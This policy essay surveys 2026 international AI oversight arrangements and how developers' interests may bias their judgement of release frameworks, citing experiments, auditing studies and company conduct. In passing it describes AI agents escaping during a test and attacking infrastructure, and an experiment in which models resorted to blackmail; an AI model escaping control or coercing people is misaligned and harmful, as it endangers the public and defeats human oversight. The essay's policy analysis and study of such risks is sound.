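While researchers drafted treaties, governments set up weaker arrangements. The European Union can order a dangerous model withdrawn, but only from its own market. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly conference, ten governments and institutions test models together, and the Council of Europe has written a treaty on AI and human rights. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Apart from the European Union's, none of these arrangements gives anyone outside a developer's own country the power to stop a release.

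### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and summarise the research in a yearly report. The resolution asks for reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel could report that a model helps people make pathogens but could not tell governments to keep the model off the market. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and researchers, which the resolution scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI.

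Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, so it has the widest membership of any arrangement for AI. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the United States and Paraguay voted against. The seabed moratorium of 1969 had a similar weakness, since the countries best able to mine opposed it. The panel can work without American support because it requires nothing of American companies, but a body that could refuse a release would need that support.

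The panel might still produce an account of the evidence that most governments accept. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, published its first report in 1990, and states agreed on a climate convention in 1992. That was fast, but the convention set no binding limits on any country's emissions.

### The network of testing institutes

An international network of AI safety institutes formed in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

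The network has no treaty behind it. Members compare methods and run joint tests, partly to find out why two teams can get different results from the same model. An international release standard would need this work, because a developer could otherwise take its model to the institute most likely to pass it. But the network cannot demand a model from a developer or block the release of one that does badly. China is not a member, so it has no particular reason to accept the network's results.

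### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan a few months later. But a signature alone does not bind a state to the rules. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and a year after it opened apparently none had.

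Article 16 comes closer to default non-deployment than anything else in an existing AI treaty. It requires each party to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But each party decides for itself, and the article covers uses rather than models. A government could ban its police from using AI to predict crimes and still allow the sale of a model that can help design a pathogen.

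The convention also excludes national defence, lets parties exempt work that protects their national security, and lets each party choose how to apply the principles to private companies. More ratifications would bring it into force but would not change these terms, so it would still be inadequate as an exit condition.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law in all 27 countries of the European Union. It applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing a systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It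 can also fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

These are real powers, but the Act lets a developer release its model without the Commission's approval. The Commission then has to find a problem and act on it. If the developer has published the weights, an order to withdraw the model will come too late.

A company can also choose not to release a system in Europe. In 2024 Meta released a version of its Llama models that could interpret images, but not in the European Union, where it said regulation was unpredictable. That choice protects Europeans from a product that might misuse their data, but not from harm that crosses borders.

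### The American and Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), published while the two sides were still choosing a date for the next round, reported that they had held none under Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led that round in September 2026, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

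A few days later Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

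It is unclear whether that exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. By the end of November, neither government appears to have announced that officials had met. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the White House could claim that an exchange had happened on time, but that was a conversation between presidents, not the official round that UDN described.

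The incident channel could prevent retaliation for an accident. If a swarm of an American company's agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and attacked Chinese power stations, China might take this for an attack by the American government. A quick message could explain what had happened and give technical details to help Chinese engineers stop the agents. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

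Even for this modest purpose, the public terms are incomplete. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the two governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1986 international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is more specific. It covers accidents that might release significant radiation into another country, and it lists the facts a government must report, such as the time, place and likely cause. It also requires the International Atomic Energy Agency to pass the information on. An AI equivalent would have to define an incident and require developers to inform their governments promptly, so that those governments could alert others.

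Release is at least on the agenda. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Exchanging testing methods falls far short of agreeing that a model must pass a test, but governments could hardly agree on the test without doing so.

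Experts disagree about how much to expect from the dialogue between the US and China. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the analyst Paul Triolo does not expect arms control but thinks the dialogue could become a way of managing crises. The governments might define red lines around AI-enabled hacking, biological threats, military escalation, stolen models and use by third parties. Brookings considers even this too ambitious for the next phase. It recommends frequent contact between technical experts from the relevant agencies, and it does not want the exchange to become a negotiation in which the two sides trade concessions.

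That could be hard to avoid while the same officials handle AI and trade. According to UDN, the two sides were preparing the November round as part of their trade consultations. Putting senior economic officials in charge helps because they can speak for their leaders. But it also tempts each side to treat a safety measure as a concession, which it can exchange for lower tariffs or easier access to chips and withdraw when the trade talks go badly.

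The one substantive AI agreement from Shenzhen shows how loose such understandings can be. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never start a major military operation without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide what makes an operation "major" and how much a person must do to count as involved.

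The leaders did put other things in writing. On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, adopted a joint declaration on strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and UN reform, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. In November 2024, Biden and Xi published their agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action, but it is harder to hold either government to it.

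### How the bodies do on the seven tests

| Test | UN panel and Dialogue | Network of institutes | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act | US–China dialogue and channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All states may attend, but nobody is bound | Ten founding members, without China | Only states that ratify; China has not signed | Any developer that sells in the EU | The two leading states and nobody else |
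| Scope | Civilian AI | Testing methods | Effects on rights and democracy; defence excluded | Civilian models on the EU market, and some internal use | Risks and incidents, so far undefined |
| Release standard | None | None | None for models | A duty to reduce systemic risk, with tiers that companies define | None |
| Verification | None | Joint tests by agreement | Parties' own reports | The Commission can demand documents and test models | None announced |
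| Authority | None | None | Left to each party | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | None |
| Enforcement | None | None | Left to each party | Fines and withdrawal orders | None |
| Durability | The Assembly can renew or end it | Members can leave at any time | Withdrawal on three months' notice | Lasts until the EU amends it | Depends on two presidents |

The EU has most of the powers that international oversight needs, but its reach is too limited. The United States and China have enough reach but have not created any such powers. These arrangements would be inadequate even in combination. If a Chinese company released a dangerous model in Brazil, for example, the European Commission would have no authority over the release, the UN panel could only describe the risk, and the United States could only send China a message about it.

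### Why nothing stronger exists

The most immediate obstacle is the American government's opposition to global rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts to establish "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, around the time of his summit with Xi (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), Trump responded to Amodei's call for slower progress by saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

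In November Trump sounded more open to international safeguards. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but when asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, Realitatea reports. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. Two governments can agree on safeguards without creating a world body, so these statements are consistent with his opposition to "globalist" rules. They suggest that his administration might accept an agreement with China long before it accepted one run by the United Nations.

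On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Wallstreetcn's *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*. China had recently founded its own organisation for international cooperation on AI. In July it also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

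Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) includes the question that prompted Guo's answer. A foreign reporter said that China had always wanted a broad approach, with ethical guidelines and procedures for keeping AI under human control, while the United States wanted a narrower one limited to safety and warnings. The reporter said the new dialogue looked more like the American idea, and asked whether China was changing its position and whether a bilateral mechanism could serve as a global framework. Guo repeated his support for the UN without answering either question directly.

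Xi's language in Shenzhen was at least compatible with oversight of releases. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. But in these accounts neither Xi nor Guo offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres or to let anyone else decide whether a Chinese model could go on sale. China risks little by supporting the UN while the United States is certain to reject a strong UN body, so China's willingness to accept one is untested.

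Both governments also treat AI as a source of power over the other. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent then said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the summit as friendly but without a major breakthrough.

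The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this rivalry partly to a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) will win a lasting strategic advantage. A government that believes this will think even a month's delay brings it closer to defeat. Companies make related arguments. In a paper on the possible balance of power in 2028, Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules, and that democracies' main advantage is computing power. Anthropic presumably wants good international rules too, but a policy of staying ahead until the rules are written gives China a reason to suspect whatever rules the leader proposes.

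The chip controls may also make a future agreement harder to verify. Plans for tracking AI chips depend on the chips coming from very few suppliers, most of them in the United States or allied countries. China has ordered few of the H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it may buy, because it is trying to build its own supply chain. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators expect further curbs only to speed up the effort. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to count chips from factories whose records no foreign government can see.

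The UN bodies, the Council of Europe convention and the AI Act all leave out military AI, although a model that can break into a power station's computers is dangerous whether a soldier or a civilian is using it. Military secrecy probably helps explain the omission. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Commanders who rely on a model in that way will not want foreigners to examine it.

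Governments might accept inspections and delays if they agreed that the danger was great enough, but there is no agreement even within the United States. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such disagreement could block a formal American treaty, which needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, a level the Convention on the Law of the Sea has never reached.

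Treaties are also slow. The Law of the Sea Convention entered into force 25 years after the seabed moratorium, and the Antarctic mining ban more than six years after it was signed. Even the AI Act, which needed no treaty, took over five years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the start of its powers over general-purpose models. In 2026 Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. A treaty that named particular models or tests would be out of date before it took effect, so it would have to set up a body that could revise them.

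Yet states have moved quickly when they agreed on the danger and the treaty required little of them. They adopted the convention on notifying nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and it took effect a month later. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The final negotiations took less than two weeks, although earlier talks had lasted years. They finished so fast partly because they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

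Verification methods are not fully ready, which is a similar obstacle, but inspectors could already check large data centres. The United States and China could therefore make a limited agreement on large training runs before solving the harder problems. They are not negotiating one, which suggests that the main obstacles are political. Better chip-monitoring devices would help governments that wanted an agreement, but they would not make a government want one if it thought the danger was small or that a lead in AI would be decisive.

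### Whether a framework is out of reach

In the earlier worked example, a system with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe was worth withholding only if oversight had at least an 80% chance of arriving within three years. The events of 2026 do not justify that much confidence that a framework passing all seven tests will arrive in that time. For now, the people who say such a framework is out of reach have the stronger case.

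International oversight of AI may still become achievable. In May Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI, in September they added the incident channel, and by November Bessent was discussing tests before release. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Washington tightened its chip controls during the same months, so cooperation and rivalry grew together, as they did between the United States and the Soviet Union. In June 1963 those two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It did not limit weapons, but the nuclear test ban followed less than two months later. The hotline did not cause the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into seeking both agreements, and nothing comparable has yet happened with AI.

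The Security Council is the only UN body that could create binding rules quickly. Altman's briefing in September 2026 had no legal effect, but Resolution 1540, which the Council passed in 2004, obliges every state to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could oblige every state to forbid the release of specified AI systems without an independent body's approval. It would bind all UN members at once, including those that disliked it. But the United States and China could each veto it, and Resolution 1540 has no inspectors, so compliance with a similar rule would be hard to verify.

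Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* suggests a slower route through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It proposes a dedicated process to work out how to verify limits on frontier AI, drawing on arms control between states that distrust each other, with an important role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, which is almost exactly the authority that existing bodies lack. The Assembly could design such a body without American consent but could not impose it on American companies, so the process would matter only if the United States and China eventually joined.

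Smaller diplomatic steps are more common, although they are harder to build on. On 25 November China and the Netherlands agreed that AI needed international cooperation and supported multilateral rules for its military uses, with a role for the UN, according to UDN's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作*. The Netherlands matters because the chip-machine maker ASML is based there. American restrictions keep ASML's newest machines out of China, and China and the Netherlands also said their talks on export controls were important. Their statement would become relevant to withholding AI systems if those talks led to a shared register of chip-making machines or of the chips they produce.

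Employees of AI laboratories have also applied pressure from inside the companies by publishing an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei linked to in September when he introduced his three-step plan. The letter binds neither companies nor states, and executives can praise it without changing a launch date. It would begin to have practical force if it led to a law requiring independent approval before release, but that law would apply in only one country unless other governments adopted it too.

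MIRI's draft agreement relies partly on whistleblowers. If many researchers in both the United States and China openly supported limits, each government would have more reason to believe that someone would report a secret project. This would require Chinese researchers to be able to speak as freely as American ones, and it is doubtful that they currently can.

The bilateral dialogue is the closest to being useful, because it already includes the two governments whose consent matters most. The two countries would have to move from exchanging test methods to adopting a common test, and then agree in writing which results keep a model off the market. Each would also need some way to check the other's results, perhaps by sending observers to the tests. Both would have to let a body outside the developer refuse a release, and accept the refusal even when the model was their own country's best.

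## The developer as judge of the frameworks on offer

If a developer may release a withheld system once an adequate international framework is in force, somebody has to decide whether a framework is adequate. The developer knows its system best, but the decision also determines when it can start earning money from the system, and the seven adequacy tests leave plenty of room for judgement.

### Three ways interest can bend judgement

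A developer that wants to sell its system has a reason to accept a weak framework. In the earlier example, waiting three years for good oversight was worth 5 to the public. If states offer a weak framework today, under which the chance of catastrophe is 5% instead of 1%, releasing under it is worth 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0, so the public should wait. But if the developer collects the benefits as revenue and bankruptcy limits its loss to 10, releasing now is worth 9.5 to it and waiting is worth only 6.9, so it would choose the weak framework even if it judged the risks correctly.

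A conscientious developer that counted all the harm could still choose the wrong framework. It would prefer the weak framework if it put the chance of catastrophe below 2.5%, because 10 − 0.025 × 200 = 5. It would therefore choose wrongly if it honestly estimated the chance at 2% when the true figure was 5%. Making the developer liable for more of the harm would help if it were calculating selfishly, but wouldn't necessarily prevent an honest mistake.

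Self-interest can also lead a developer to reject every framework. A company that no framework covers has no foreign inspectors. If its hold applies only to release, it can keep using the system internally while nobody else has it. It could say that none of the frameworks met its high standards, and many people would praise its caution.

A developer might also favour a framework because it burdens rivals more. If compliance cost each company $100 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $500 million. The larger company might support the rule for that reason, although the rule could still be a good one.

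Self-interest can explain whatever a developer decides, so it is a poor explanation by itself. To show bias, a critic needs evidence that people judge the same facts differently when their interests differ. Experimenters can test for this by randomly assigning people different interests.

### The lawsuit experiment

For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each estimated a fair settlement and predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Participants earned a $1 bonus if their prediction was within $5,000 of the judge's figure.

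The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. Each five-minute round without agreement cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and the others only after reading it and making their estimates. In the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) explains that this design rests on the idea that people may find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

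When people learned their roles before predicting the award, the motorcyclists' predictions averaged about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after predicting, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Some of the $7,000 gap is probably chance, since nobody had a side when they made those predictions. People in both conditions had the same file and the same reward for accuracy, so the difference came from when they learned their roles.

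Telling people about the bias does not remove it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people warned about the bias expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A developer's executives could sincerely agree that companies are biased about regulation and still trust their own view of a particular treaty.

The experiment applies to AI in one important way. A draft treaty, like the case file, is ambiguous enough to support more than one reading, and a developer reads it already knowing which reading would be more profitable. But the participants were playing for a few dollars over half an hour, while a developer has months, expert staff and some employees who want it to be stricter, so the effect in a company could be smaller or larger. The researchers could also compare the participants' guesses with a judge's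 award, and nobody has an equivalent figure for whether a treaty's inspections are good enough.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An obvious response is to let someone else judge. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a change to this arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

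For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The remaining plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when 59% actually did. The readings they reported often fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant, and the plants responded to the more honest audits by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

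Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their headline results don't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors and how much from the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements probably mattered, because an auditor who invents a reading has to worry that someone else will take a real one. That threat does less to prevent sincere mistakes, since an auditor who believes a wrong answer has no reason to fear being checked.

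*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes an experiment in which people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

The Gujarat results are a good reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their own assessors. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if developers stopped doing so. An engineer can measure the particles from a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous or a treaty is adequate. The regulator also had many auditors to choose from, but few organisations can assess a frontier model, and several of them already work with the companies they would judge.

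### OpenAI and binding rules

OpenAI's record on regulation shows how hard it is to tell interest from bias outside an experiment. In September 2022 the company sent European officials a paper about the draft AI Act. The paper, which TIME reported on in June 2023, argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Legislators were then considering how far the Act's strictest duties should apply to general-purpose models. The final law does not treat all such models as high-risk, but other companies lobbied for the same result, so it's hard to say how much OpenAI influenced it.

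In May 2023 OpenAI proposed an international authority for superintelligence. The same month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI was supporting strict oversight of systems it had not yet built while objecting to a law that would soon apply to its products. It told TIME that it had sent the 2022 paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

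OpenAI plainly had a financial interest in a lighter Act, but that does not show its judgement was biased. GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards, and the company may have been right about it. It would be stronger evidence of bias if OpenAI's staff had rated GPT-3 as safer than equally expert outsiders did. An internal document in which staff rated the model as more dangerous than the company had told the officials would point to dishonesty instead.

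By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for binding national safety rules, as Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported a week after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The July attack on Hugging Face may have changed the company's mind. A national law can also suit a large company, particularly if it overrides stricter state laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described the AI industry's push for such a law in October 2025, along with political funds set up to influence elections. Both explanations may be partly true, but neither shows that OpenAI would accept an international body with power over its releases.

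### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to independent evaluations. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment rather than a penalty.

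The accord would fail most of the adequacy tests, and no signatory appears to have called it an international framework. It matters here mainly because a company can use a weak standard in place of a stronger one. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when the company announced its evaluators in November, it said the arrangement supported its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and worries that OpenAI was walking it back.

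OpenAI may instead have regarded the first agreements as a trial before giving fuller access. But a developer that wanted to release a withheld system could similarly point to an agreement it had kept and say little about the more demanding one it had promised to wait for. A policy can prevent this by naming the body that decides whether a new agreement meets the condition for release.

### Anthropic's flotation

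Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that Tech Trenches puts at $81 billion. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic has a financial interest in less caution, because the company made it in a document with legal force.

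The warning could also make caution easier, because shareholders who bought after reading it would find it harder to claim that a safety delay surprised them. But Anthropic would still have to explain any disappointing quarterly results, and its employees would see the value of their shares change daily.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening when Amodei published his essay on the November pause, as Nolan reported. Other events may have contributed to the rise, so it does not establish that the pause was good for business. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares, and other investors may have bought early. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread over the weekend, though the company had not confirmed them.

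Investors had also known from the prospectus since October that Anthropic was delaying a training run, so the rise doesn't cleanly measure how they valued the delay. It does suggest that they didn't consider the announcement as a whole very costly. The classifiers might still have needed the extra work even if the announcement had made shareholders richer.

Anthropic's release dates are a more direct test of its judgement. It released Fable 5.2 ten days before the flotation and announced the release pause three weeks after the launch. The company had an interest in launching a product before it sold shares, though both decisions may have been right. Outsiders could judge whether they were if Anthropic published the standard its classifiers had to meet for each model, when it set that standard, and the test results. A standard that became stricter only after the flotation, without new evidence,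 would be a sign of bias.

### The charges of capture and self-serving design

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that was damaging start-ups.

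Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them made no sense. He added that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a fairly good answer to the charge about small start-ups, but it does not protect a rival whose revenue is just over the limit and still far below Anthropic's.

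According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Sacks had also attacked the evidence of danger, saying that tests of whether models deceive people were "effectively designed to grab headlines". The UK's AI Security Institute had just criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The lead researcher on an Anthropic experiment in which models resorted to blackmail said he had wanted a shockingly harmful demonstration to educate people about the risks. Researchers who defend this approach say that it shows what a model can do, even if not how often it would do it. The criticism of the tests is serious, but it concerns their method and would apply equally if a university with nothing to sell had run them.

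Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, has accused companies of wanting weak rules. She welcomed Amodei's September call to slow down, but wrote that his proposals could be an effort to pre-empt government regulation. She made a similar complaint about a standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis, who had recently stepped down as head of Google DeepMind. She thought the body would give companies too much influence over its organisation and finances.

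Amodei partly answered this in his November essay, where he wrote that letting big technology companies regulate themselves could not be "a complete solution". He also said, in passages that thezvi quotes with approval, that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further and should not protect companies from lawsuits.

A draft bill that leaked in October is harder for Anthropic to explain. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing led it to conclude that the risks were unacceptable. He also reasonably wanted safeguards against political favouritism. But under the draft Anthropic was promoting in Congress, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. By Tech Trenches' account, it would need to show an imminent risk of more than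 $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text surfaced, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change that part.

Critics could fairly say that Anthropic asked Congress for less than it asked for in public. The company might answer that the public essay described the goal and the draft described what Congress might pass. Either way, the draft puts the burden of proof on the government, so a model whose danger was uncertain would stay on sale. A developer that considered this an adequate national rule might well accept the same burden of proof in a treaty.

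### Criteria fixed in advance

A developer can reduce the room for bias by deciding what it will accept before it knows which answer would suit it. In the lawsuit experiment, people who judged the case file before learning their roles settled more often. A developer always knows its role, but it can write its criteria before it has a finished system to release and before it has seen the frameworks on offer.

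Babcock and colleagues tested another method on 49 pairs of business students, using the same lawsuit. In 23 pairs, each person had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676. A developer could likewise be required to write down the best arguments against a framework it wanted to accept, or for one it wanted to reject.

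Later results are less encouraging. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tested 468 law students from 12 American schools. Listing weaknesses made the students' predictions of the judge's award less biased, but not their opinions of what settlement would be fair. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study in which listing weaknesses did not work on practising lawyers with real cases, perhaps because the lawyers cared more about winning. In another study, a reward of 100 euros for an accurate prediction did not reduce the bias.

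Judging whether a framework's verification is adequate is closer to giving an opinion about fairness than to making a prediction. Criteria should therefore replace that judgement with factual questions where possible, such as whether foreign inspectors have visited every declared data centre in the past six months and whether anyone has refused them entry. Somebody would still have to decide that six months was short enough, but they could do so years before a particular release depended on it.

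Criteria set in advance also need protection from later changes. Anthropic changed its promise about defining ASL-4 without needing anyone's permission. A developer might have good reasons to revise a criterion, since tests and technology change, but the revision could require an outside body's approval. Otherwise the developer could amend its criteria whenever they became inconvenient.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

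Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Amodei said these evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which cites two unnamed people. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

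Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. The agreement that OpenAI reached in November with Apollo Research is narrower.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, but not the company's internal Slack messages |
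| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak freely to approved employees, but must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
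| If they disagree | METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it hid | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said to "imagine being an 'employee'" without Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. The limit on conversations matters because employees can tell an evaluator what the official documents leave out. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

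OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Its three other evaluators are METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

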